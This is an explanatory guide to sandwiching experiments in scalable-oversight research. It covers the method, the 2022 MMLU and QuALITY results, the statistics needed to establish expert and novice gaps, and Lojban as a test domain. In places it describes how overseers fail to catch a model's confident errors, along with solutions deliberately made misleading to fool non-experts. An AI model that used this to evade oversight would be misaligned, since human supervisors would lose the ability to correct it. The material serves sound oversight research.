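# Finding domains where human experts still outperform AI models, for sandwiching experiments on oversight

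## What a sandwiching experiment is and why it needs experts who beat the model

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people can supervise an AI model that outperforms them. Researchers pick a task on which the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than specialists, so its ability is sandwiched between theirs. The ordinary participants try to get reliable work out of the model, and the specialists then score the result. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. The AI company Anthropic published a first experiment along these lines in 2022.

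### Why supervision gets harder

AI companies steer language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widespread method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A rater who cannot follow a proof or a diagnosis will reward answers that look right, and training will then produce more of them, whether or not they are correct. A business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract has a mild version of this problem, because the owner knows what the deal should achieve but cannot tell whether the draft achieves it.

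Scalable oversight refers to methods of reliably supervising AI systems on tasks where they may outperform their supervisors. The term's meaning has shifted slightly since 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues asked how to align a model's training with only limited human attention. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead emphasizes that the system may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. Researchers have proposed several methods, such as debate, in which a model argues both for and against an answer in front of a human judge. These methods are still mostly research ideas, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

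An oversight method is hard to test on questions where nobody can tell whether the model's answers are right, because nobody can then tell whether the method worked. Questions where everybody can judge the answers don't make a good test either, since people don't need the method for those.

### Cotra's proposal

Cotra got around this by making use of differences in what people know. Her main example was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 was trained on a lot of writing about illness and seemed able in principle to give better advice than strangers on an internet forum, but a plain question tended to produce text like a random internet user's. Bowman and colleagues point out that the training text contained far more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also a lot of dated, debunked or uninformed material.

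A group of people with no medical training try to get the model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. For example, they might ask the same question in many different ways and keep only the answers that stay the same and come with consistent reasons. Clinicians then grade the advice. The participants are in roughly the position that everyone may one day be in with a stronger model, except that here clinicians can identify their mistakes.

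Cotra also suggested having people who cannot program supervise a model that writes code, or having people who know no French supervise a translation model with only a dictionary to help them. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, for which nobody can write down a simple formula for success. Go does not qualify, even though DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played it better than any human, because wins and losses were an adequate training signal without human judgement.

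Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol with three roles:

- **The non-experts** are the overseers. They understand what the task is and make an honest effort, but they lack some skill or knowledge without which they can neither do the task reliably nor check the model's work.
- **The model** is the party they oversee. It has most or all of the skills the task needs, but does not reliably apply them when someone simply asks.
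- **The experts** have everything they need to judge the work. They serve only as the reference, meaning the source of the trusted score at the end.

Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as further training on good examples or a few worked examples in the prompt, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable in that sense but still does poorly when asked directly. The non-experts' job is to get the model to perform well without the good examples, which only experts could supply.

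The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try different approaches until they are convinced that the model performs the task well. The experts then review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to revise the oversight method, then send non-experts through the inner loop again. The aim is a method that lets people complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, without expert feedback, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

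Experts take part only at the end of the experiment, and non-experts may not consult experts' writings, such as textbooks. If non-experts had expert help in the inner loop, the experiment would show only that people can supervise a model with that help, which is no use when the model knows more than the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design. Users without software expertise supervise a model that writes the requirements document for a piece of software, and the paper measures success by how close they come to the result of expert supervision.

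### The two inequalities

A domain is fit for sandwiching only if three scores on the same items fall in this order:

> expert > overseen model > unaided non-expert

The expert gap is expert performance minus the overseen model's performance. The novice gap is the model's performance minus that of non-experts working alone. Both gaps must be positive, for different reasons.

The novice gap makes the experiment a test of supervising a superior. Without it, participants can do the task themselves or mark the model's answers from their own knowledge, so a good result is little evidence of how they would cope with a model whose answers they could not check. The size of the gap depends heavily on what help "unaided" participants may use. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, together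 with answers from GPT-4 that were right 75% of the time. A separate group of ten people, who had web search but no AI, averaged 73%. Ten people give only a rough estimate, but with web search allowed there was hardly any novice gap.

The expert gap supplies a score that can be trusted and room for oversight to show its worth. Suppose the model gets 75 questions in 100 right. An overseer who copies every answer also gets 75 without supervising anything. Experts who get 90 show that another 15 points were there to be won, and an oversight method earns credit for as many of them as it recovers. Now suppose that the model gets 92. Copying beats the experts, and a method that recovers expert judgement perfectly would lower the score. Worse, on the questions where the expert and the model disagree and one of them is right, it is more often the model. An expert who marks the model's answer wrong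 is then weak evidence that it is wrong. (Experts can be unreliable judges for other reasons too, and some tasks allow a different reference, such as a proof checker.)

Both gaps can vary within a single domain. They depend on which people take part, how long they have, and how hard the researchers work at elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, computing time or training to bring out a model's best performance.

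### What else a project needs

A project must satisfy both inequalities, but it can do so and still be uninformative. Daniel Ziegler, an AI safety researcher, proposed four criteria in response to Cotra's proposal and applied them to an example of his own, in which a model answers questions about documents almost as long as it can read at once. The labelers, the people whose ratings train the model, each see only snippets of about 200 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word).

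| Criterion | What it asks for | Ziegler's score for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned metric | A trustworthy measure of success, from experts or another source of truth | 5/5: people who read the whole document can judge the answers |
| A model better than the labelers | The model can outperform the people who train it | 3/5: true only because of an artificial limit on what the labelers see |
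| Headroom | Simple methods fall well short, mainly because the training objective is wrong | 2/5: simply asking an existing model may already come close to the best result |
| A plan of attack | A reasonably simple method that should beat the simple ones | 4/5: several are available |

The first two rows restate the inequalities in practical terms. Headroom adds the question of why the model trails the experts. The model may lack the ability, in which case the remedy is a better model, or its training may not have brought out the ability it has, in which case better oversight can help. Ziegler's ideal was a task on which making the model larger doesn't improve performance, but he would accept one on which both size and better supervision help. He expected his own example to meet only the weaker standard.

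He gave the model 3/5 partly because of a difficulty that anyone designing such a task will face. If a single passage settles the question, overseeing the answer is too easy, but if the question requires combining several passages, the model may fail too, which leaves no novice gap.

Ziegler relayed an approach suggested by another researcher, William Saunders. One model learns to judge whether a snippet supports an answer. A second searches the whole document for the quotation that the first model will rate most convincing, and a third picks the answer with the best evidence. The scheme fails when a quotation is misleading out of context, or when its relevance becomes clear only after several steps. Ziegler hoped the field could find better projects than his example.

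### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues set out to show that usable tasks existed. They chose two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, from law to medicine. QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tests comprehension of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Any fluent, college-educated reader can answer its questions given the 15 to 30 minutes needed to read the passage, so Bowman and colleagues allowed only five. This time limit made participants non-experts on QuALITY, whereas on MMLU they were non-experts because they lacked knowledge of the subjects.

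Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten participants, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with help from an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, then a different 100 without it, and could not use the web in either case. Participants could ask the assistant anything, and could reset the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer again. They also stated how confident they were in each answer.

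| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Unaided people, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The best prompting method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and use the answer from the attempt that a separate scoring model rated highest. On MMLU, the prompt also contained five solved questions. The weighted votes combine the four participants' answers according to their stated confidence.

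People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and 18 to 28 points higher than they did alone. This closed roughly 40% of the gap between the model and experts on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY. With only 100 questions per condition, the 95% margin of error on a score of about 75% could be as much as 8 points either way. The advantage over the model is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

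The expert gap was about 24 points on MMLU and 27 on QuALITY, while the novice gap was 18 on QuALITY but only 8 on MMLU. That 8-point gap depended on how the model was asked, since it scored exactly the same as the unaided people when asked directly. It also depended on scoring people individually, because their weighted vote slightly beat the model's best result. The choice of participants mattered as much. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, reports 34.5% for crowd workers without special training, far below the 57.2% scored by Surge's careful participants.

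The expert row also needs care, because its MMLU figure of 89.8% is an estimate. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" based it on the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where the original exams published them (about 87% for the US medical licensing exams), and on educated guesses elsewhere. The QuALITY figure was measured, but on people without the five-minute limit.

Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each group. The MMLU participant scored 84% unaided, against an average of 57% for the other four, and the QuALITY participant scored 89% when the others averaged 49%. Both beat the model's best result without its help, so their novice gap was negative and they could not serve as non-experts. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but based on other interactions with them, they believed the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading,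 respectively. They acknowledge that removing these participants makes it harder to observe cases in which the model's help does no good. A screening test before the experiment would have avoided the choice of whether to remove them.

The experiment also relaxed Cotra's proposal in two ways. First, participants could only talk to the model, whereas the full design also lets them retrain it or inspect its workings. Bowman and colleagues consider success under this restriction nearly as good as success under the full design, since people who can reliably get correct answers from a model could later use those answers to train it. Second, the experiment used an answer key instead of live experts. This makes scoring easy and repeatable, but it limits the research to questions with one unambiguous answer and leaves unknown how well the model would have done under expert supervision.

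The experiment also differed from real supervision by showing participants the correct answer after every question, so that they could learn which tactics worked. Real supervisors don't have those answers, and much of the difficulty is deciding when a method has become trustworthy. The feedback seems to have taught participants little, as their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

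Participants learned reasonable strategies. On MMLU, they trusted the model on isolated facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked it about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, with a reset in between. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the passage for them. People were still confidently wrong at times, which is the failure that matters most for oversight. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes accepted the model's false claims when these sounded confident and plausible, because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

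It is unclear how much the result reflects oversight rather than just the combination of what the participants and the model each knew. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, 4.5 on average against 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. A replication showed the same pattern more strongly, but there was no such pattern on QuALITY. The MMLU pattern is consistent with participants answering when they knew and deferring to the model when they didn't, a strategy that beats either party alone without anyone evaluating an argument. It is also consistent with hard questions leading to longer conversations, and the data do not distinguish between these explanations.

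In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban that few of them could have answered already. Participants scored 55% unaided, little better than guessing between two options. With help from a chat model they scored 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers every time. The gap between unaided novices and the model was 20 points, but assisted participants did not show the advantage over the model alone that Bowman and colleagues had found. The tasks, models and participants all differed, so this does not refute the earlier result. It does suggest that the MMLU half of that result came more from combining the participants' knowledge with the model's than from supervision.

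Nobody could repeat that half today with a leading model. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the best MMLU score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, and then to 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The o1 score is above the estimated expert level. Datasets made for oversight research have a similar problem. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a group of datasets in which experts marked the errors in flawed solutions, found that the leading models at the time already matched or exceeded its conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets.

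## How to test whether a domain is usable

Published scores rarely show whether a domain is fit for sandwiching, because the experts, the model and the non-experts have usually answered different questions under different conditions. Some expert scores, like MMLU's, are also partly guesswork. A research team therefore needs to run its own screening test before recruiting for the main experiment. The test has six steps: fix the task and the reference, measure all three parties on the same items, bring out the model's best performance, check that the experts agree, check for leaked items, and decide whether to use the domain.

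### Fixing the task and the reference

Before anyone sees the model's answers, the team writes down what counts as an item, how much time people get, which tools each party may use and what supplies the trusted score. Teams go wrong when they settle disputed items one by one during scoring. The sign of this is an answer key that keeps changing, mostly in the experts' favour. The team should also keep every response to every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that average scores hide bad questions, which item-level records can expose.

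The team must also decide whether it needs experts who can do the task or who can judge it. Most published baselines measure how well experts do a task, but in Cotra's design the experts judge the model's work, and experts who outperform the model at a task are not necessarily better than it at judging answers. Checking a proof can take less skill than finding it, so an expert who solves fewer problems than the model may still catch most of its errors. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows that even partial judgments are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. A specialist who cannot answer a question that spans several fields can often still rule out an option that falls within their own.

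Judging a solution can also be harder than producing one. Recchia and colleagues point to 2025 research in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong solutions to programming problems that the models could solve themselves. Experts may have similar trouble, especially with long and fluent answers.

To test both solving and judging, each expert can solve half of the items alone and judge the model's answers to the other half, with the halves swapped between experts. The judging score must be reported separately for the model's right and wrong answers, because if the model is right on 75% of items, an expert who approves everything also scores 75% but catches no errors. If overall accuracy is high but few errors are caught, the team has mistaken agreement with the model for judgement. The trusted score must come from a more reliable source than the expert being tested, such as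 an answer key, a proof checker or a panel with more time.

### Measuring everyone on the same items

Human baselines tend to be poorly documented. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and language. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. Without a stated time limit, readers can't tell whether a low human score reflects lack of skill or lack of time.

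*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and models the same instructions, response format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to report any differences in conditions, such as grading people only on questions that match their expertise. If the model has to answer every question, that difference alone can make the experts score higher. Comparing each expert with the model on only the items that expert attempted avoids this problem.

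The experts who provide the human baseline should not have written the test items. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, recruited a separate group for its baseline and matched each person to questions in their own subfield. About three quarters held doctorates. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, paid 24 researchers to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same time, computing budget and coding model as the AI systems, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

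Counting only the better of two expert attempts raises the human score. If each expert succeeds 70% of the time and their failures are independent, at least one of the two succeeds 91% of the time. The comparison is fair only if the model also gets two attempts and keeps the better one. A team that compares the best human attempt with the model's average will find an expert gap where none exists. That gap disappears when the team averages both sides.

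Experts and non-experts may also consult an AI model without saying so. *TasteVal* barred its experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, and Recchia and colleagues had participants record their screens while they did research. Researchers can also detect hidden AI use by comparing wrong answers. On four-option questions, two people who err independently will pick the same wrong option about a third of the time if the wrong options are equally tempting. If people's wrong answers match the model's far more often than they match each other's, they have probably been asking the model.

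### How many items the test needs

Suppose experts get 85 of 100 items right and the model gets 70. If the two scores come from independent samples of *n* items each, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

> 1.96 × √[(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30) / *n*]

With *n* = 100 this comes to about 11 points, so the gap is 15 ± 11 points. The experts are almost certainly ahead, but their lead could be anywhere from 4 to 26 points. Narrower gaps need far more items, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many. To measure a 5-point gap (90% against 85%) to within 2.5 points, the team needs about 1,340 items.

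Pairing reduces the number. When the experts and the model answer the same items, some items are hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the team subtracts one score from the other item by item. If *b* is the share of items that only the experts get right and *c* the share that only the model gets right, the gap is *b* − *c* and its margin is

> 1.96 × √[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*]

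Items that both get right or both get wrong count toward neither *b* nor *c*, so the margin shrinks as the two agree more. The table gives the number of items needed to measure a gap to within half its size, first with independent samples and then with paired items whose two sets of scores correlate at 0.5.

| Experts | Model | Gap and margin | Items, independent | Items, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
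| 85% | 70% | 15 ± 7.5 | 230 | 120 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 ± 5 | 380 | 200 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 ± 2.5 | 1,340 | 680 |
| 90% | 88% | 2 ± 1 | 7,510 | 3,770 |

A correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic for people and models, because they often find different things hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) reports the counts needed to check this, comparing the majority answer of lay participants with that of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 952 items.

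| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 390 | 85 |
| People wrong | 266 | 211 |

The model's lead is (266 − 85) / 952, or 19 points. The margin of error is 4.3 points if the scores are treated as independent and 3.7 points if they are paired by item. Because the correlation between the scores is only about 0.28, pairing reduces the number of items needed by 28% rather than by half.

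A team that only wants to know whether a gap exists needs fewer items. Under the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), about 350 paired items with a correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The software library *evalci* (2026) does such calculations and lets the user set how much the two sides being compared find the same items difficult. Asking the model each question several times and averaging the results also makes its score more precise. In one of Miller's examples, using four answers per item instead of one halves the variance of the model's score.

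All these figures assume that the items are independent, and often they aren't. Ten questions about one patient's records give less information than ten questions about ten patients. Miller recalculated the standard error, which is roughly half the 95% margin, for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Allowing for the grouping of questions by passage raised it from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test gave about as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions. According to a 2026 analysis summarized in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

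Answers from the same person also tend to be similar, so treating them as independent can make the margin of error too small. Recchia and colleagues gave ten people web search but no AI, and their 480 answers averaged 73%. The margin is 4 points if the answers are treated as independent. But one participant scored 50% and another 90%, and a margin calculated from the ten individual averages is about 9 points. A screening test with three experts has the same weakness, however many items they answer. If the experts' individual scores differ by more than the reported margin, the team needs more experts rather than more items.

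In practice, experts' time limits how many items a test can include. Recchia and colleagues paid their freelance participants $17.50 per question for roughly 20 minutes of research. At that rate, one pass through 1,340 items takes about 450 hours and costs about $23,000, and specialists charge more than freelancers. Few projects can afford to measure a 5-point expert gap precisely, so it is worth looking for a domain with a wide gap.

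### Bringing out the model's best performance

Poor elicitation exaggerates the experts' lead over the model. In the 2022 MMLU experiment, Bowman and colleagues' model scored 57.2% when asked directly, 61.9% with five solved questions added to the prompt, and 65.6% with their best method. If they had only asked the model directly, they would have measured the experts' lead as 33 points instead of 24.

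A task's format can also hide a model's ability. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reviews research showing that incidental demands of a task can mask what a model can do, and that asking a model a question is not equivalent to measuring the probability it assigns to each answer. A model that can make the diagnosis but fails to fill in the required form has a formatting problem. Missing context has a similar effect, for example when the experts have a client's history and the model doesn't.

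A reasonable procedure is to set aside practice items and improve the model's setup on them until the score stops rising, starting with better prompts, then adding longer reasoning and more attempts, then search and other tools, and finally fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). The team then runs the best configuration once on the test items. A score that was still rising when the team stopped suggests unfinished elicitation, as does a cluster of failures on easy items. On one set of search questions, Xu and colleagues found 12 that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong, and all 12 could be answered with a single look-up. These failures look more like poor searching than a limit on the model's ability.

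Elaborate methods of improving a model's answers don't always help. Recchia and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how their two best participants had done their research, then had it generate similar research for 362 new questions. Its answers were no better than when they asked it directly. A second system, which broke answers into separate claims and checked each by web search, did no better. In an earlier experiment, they had GPT-3.5 imitate the way each participant had questioned it. Imitating one participant's long conversations raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9% on a set of 72 questions. Luck probably accounts for part of the increase, because this was the best of 192 attempts on a small set, but a change of that size could eliminate a 10-point gap between experts and the model.

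Fine-tuning and solved examples use correct answers that non-expert overseers wouldn't have, so it makes sense to report two scores for the model. Its best score with expert examples shows whether the experts are really ahead, while its best score without them is the fairer baseline for the overseers.

### Checking that the experts agree

Reference answers are only as reliable as the experts who supply them, so at least two experts should answer or judge each item separately before they discuss it. Suppose two experts disagree on 20% of a set of two-option questions. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%, and it is lower if they also share mistakes. If the model scores 88%, the experts' average lead over it is at most two percentage points.

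The usual shortcut is to treat one person's verdict as the truth, as FindTheFlaws did for some of its expert baselines. A sign of this shortcut is that nobody can say how often a second expert would have reached the same verdict. High agreement can also mislead. Two experts who each approve 90% of the model's answers at random will agree 82% of the time. It is more informative to measure how often they agree that an answer is wrong and agree on the reason.

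Discussion resolves some disagreements that arose because one expert overlooked something or the question was ambiguous, but others remain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Existing oversight methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part of a problem, but experts may still disagree on questions like this one. A team can drop such items, but the ones that remain will be easier than the domain as a whole. If this removes most of the interesting items, the domain needs another kind of reference.

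### Checking for leaked items

If a model saw the test questions and their answers during training, its score overstates its ability, which hides a real expert gap and exaggerates the novice gap. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, which drew heavily on public datasets.

The most direct check for leakage is to write new items of the same kind and difficulty. If the experts score the same on the old and new items but the model does worse on the new ones, leakage is the likely reason. The comparison has little power with small sets. With 100 items in each set and a model scoring about 70%, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 13 points, so only a severe leak would stand out. Building the test from unpublished material is safer. Recchia and colleagues had an expert write their Lojban questions from scratch. For law and surgery, they had experts alter published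 questions so that participants could not find the answers by searching for the wording. Altering the wording protects less well against a model that remembers the underlying case.

Answers can also leak through the format. The file for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, lists the correct answer first, and Xu and colleagues always showed it to participants as the first option. Participants chose the first option on 38% of these questions and 21% of other multiple-choice questions, which Xu and colleagues treat as evidence of a bias. But because the first option was always correct on the GPQA questions, the comparison cannot separate people who noticed the pattern from people who knew the answer. Shuffling the options would have avoided the problem.

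### The share of the gap recovered

Once a domain has both gaps, researchers need a measure of how well an oversight method does there. A natural one is the share of the expert gap that it recovers:

> share recovered = (assisted − model) / (expert − model)

A share of 0 means the overseers did no better than copying the model, and a share of 1 means they matched the experts. For MMLU in 2022, overseers using the model scored 75.4%, the model alone scored 65.6%, and experts scored an estimated 90.0%. The overseers therefore closed 9.8 of the 24.4 points between the model and the experts, a share of about 0.40.

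An error in any of the three scores makes the measure wrong. Using the model's direct score of 57.2% as the baseline would make the share 55%. Changing only the expert figure, which relies on guesswork, to 85% would make it 51%. If the assisted score was off by up to 8 points in either direction, which is possible with only 100 questions, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 73%.

These problems get worse as the gap shrinks, because the gap is the denominator. If the model scores 85%, experts 90% and assisted people 87%, the share is again 40%, but a one-point change in the assisted score would move it to 20% or 60%. In the MMLU experiment, a one-point change moves the share by only 4 percentage points. When the model and the experts are level, the share is undefined. Once the model is ahead, the share can be positive even though the assisted people made the answers worse. For example,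 if the model scores 92%, experts 90% and assisted people 91%, the formula gives 50%.

Researchers should therefore always report the gain over the model with its margin of error, and add the share of the expert gap closed only when that gap is clearly larger than its own margin of error. They should also say what the top of the scale represents. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, for example, uses experts supervising the model rather than experts working alone. This is closer to Cotra's design, and it is a stricter standard wherever experts work better with the model than without it.

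### Whether overseers can find the errors

A wide expert gap shows that the model makes errors experts would not, but not that non-experts can tell which answers contain them. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants mostly could not tell which answers contained errors.

In the first experiment, 192 people scored 71% with help from the chat model GPT-3.5. Each answered four questions alone, then talked to the model and could change their answers. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5's direct answer was right on exactly three of each participant's four. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both options. Their final score was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to be conclusive. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers, although those who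 had read both arguments did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong.

In the published results, the model was wrong on 192 of the questions, one per participant. Participants still answered 72 of these (38%) correctly, which raised their accuracy relative to the model's by about 9 points. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also got about 18% of the questions that the model had right wrong, which lowered it by 13 points. The 72 successes overstate participants' skill at finding errors. In 20 of those conversations GPT-3.5 switched to the correct answer itself, and in only 40 did participants draw out a contradiction or work out the answer from what they had learned.

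Overseers improve on a model's accuracy only if they correct more answers than they spoil by changing right ones to wrong, and a more accurate model gives them more right answers to spoil. When the model is right 75% of the time, right answers outnumber wrong ones three to one, so overseers must correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they spoil right ones. The participants corrected wrong answers at about twice the rate at which they spoiled right ones. They would need more than nine times the rate with a model that is right 90% of the time, and more than nineteen times with one that is right 95% of the time.

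In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people better conditions. They hired 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six lines of inquiry that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer. The freelancers with these suggestions scored 73% and those without them scored 74%. Both scores were about the same as that of the ten people who had no AI help, and slightly below the score from copying GPT-4's answers.

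Doing the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the answer must be correct. Experts reviewed the research suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods on lay people, and that stronger methods, such as a debate over several rounds, might do better.

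Xu and colleagues asked how much people could add if someone knew when to listen to them. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. They excluded one source from the analysis because GPT-5-mini already scored 98% on it, and used part of the rest to tune their methods, which left the 952 test items. About 420 people recruited online answered the items, with at least three answers per item. These participants could use the web and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so they were not strictly unaided.

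On 85 items (8.9%), the majority of people were right and the model was wrong. Someone who always knew whom to trust would have scored 77.8%, against 68.9% for the model. Xu and colleagues used stated confidence to choose between the two and reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone. Their best method passed only 9 of the 85 items to people, because the model was nearly as confident on those 85 (65% on average) as on the answers it had right (about 77 to 81%). On the deception items, its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

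The 0.4-point gain is indistinguishable from zero. Xu and colleagues had planned for at least 1,500 items because an earlier study found a gain of 1.6 points, and they estimate that their test had about a 5% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4. The 8.9% is better established, but it describes lay people and one small model. Experts would probably have been right on more of the items that the model missed, and a leading model would have missed fewer.

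Showing people the model's reasoning reproduced the problem that Recchia and colleagues had found. On 122 items where GPT-5-mini was unsure, a new group of participants saw its two most likely answers with an explanation of each. Their accuracy was 38%, compared with 28% for people without this help. The gain was 17 points where the model's answer was right, but where it was wrong the gain was only 5 points, which could be due to chance. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

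Screening should include a small trial with overseers. A few non-experts use the method the experiment will test to accept or reject each of the model's answers. If they reject wrong answers hardly more often than right ones, the domain will not be informative about that method, even if experts far outperform the model. It might still suit a different method, or serve as a hard case for later ones.

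### Deciding

The team should set its thresholds before it sees the results. A sensible minimum is for both gaps to have 95% intervals entirely above zero, with the model at its best and doubtful items removed. The team can first check its procedure by splitting repeated answers from the same model into two batches and comparing them, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. If a gap appears between the batches, something is wrong with the scoring or the statistics.

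A team that screens many domains will find some that look usable by chance. If experts and the model actually perform equally well in 20 domains, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant expert lead. Corrections for multiple comparisons, which *evalci* can apply, require stronger evidence as the number of domains grows. The simplest safeguard is to test the chosen domain again on new items.

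A team can't make a weak domain usable just by keeping the items the model got wrong. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting any item right. The items it failed on the first attempt will show a score of 0% and a large gap between the model and experts, but the model will get about 70% of them right when the team asks again. Narrowing a domain works only if the team can describe what the hard items have in common, write new items that fit the description, and find the gap on those too.

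## Constructed languages

A constructed language is one that people have deliberately designed, such as Lojban, Klingon or Esperanto. These languages are appealing for sandwiching partly because hardly anyone speaks them, so non-experts are easy to find. Models also have little text to learn from. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi et al., 2026) combined public collections with texts from more than 30 websites and obtained about 45,000 Lojban sentences paired with English translations, against 21 million for Esperanto. The rules are written down, and in Lojban, which is based on formal logic, they are strict enough that a parser (a program that analyses a sentence's grammar) can check whether a sentence follows them. A few people have worked with Lojban for a decade or more and can judge things that the parser can't, such as whether an explanation of a sentence is sound.

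*FindTheFlaws* created its Lojban questions by taking sentences from a random sentence generator, confirming with a parser that they were grammatical, and scrambling the words to make an ungrammatical alternative. The task is to pick the grammatical version. This method can supply as many items as a screening test needs with almost no effort. The drawback of Lojban's strict rules is that a model allowed to run the same parser can answer the questions without knowing any Lojban.

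Research on models and unfamiliar languages covers three situations, and an expert lead in one is weak evidence of a lead in the others. An existing constructed language has a community, and its experts have years of practice. A newly invented, unpublished language has no experts except its inventors, and everyone else, human or model, starts from the same grammar book. A linguistics puzzle has no grammar book, so the solver has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language, usually a natural one, from a page of examples.

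### Lojban experts against models

The most direct comparison of Lojban experts with models comes from *FindTheFlaws*, which tests them on judging solutions rather than writing them. Each item contains a question and a worked solution that experts have confirmed or found to be flawed. The judge, a person or a model, says whether the solution is flawed. If it is, the judge must also describe the error, and a Claude model decides whether that description matches the experts'.

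To obtain flawed solutions for Lojban, surgery and law, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each argue for both answers to 113 two-choice questions. This gave 452 arguments, half of them for the wrong answer. Two experts checked every sentence of each Lojban and surgery argument, and three checked each legal one. A sentence counted as flawed if at least two experts objected to it and as correct if none did. The researchers dropped sentences that only one expert objected to.

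For medicine, they chose 319 exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. Two clinicians assessed GPT-4's explanation for each question, typically spending about half an hour on it. On 97 questions neither clinician agreed with the official answer, so the main analysis uses the other 222.

The science set uses 191 questions from GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 drafted a misleading solution to each, and 20 specialists, most with doctorates, edited most of the drafts to fool a non-expert with web access. Another set of 95 problems, mostly in mathematics and physics, pairs correct solutions with copies in which GPT-4 planted an error that the researchers then checked.

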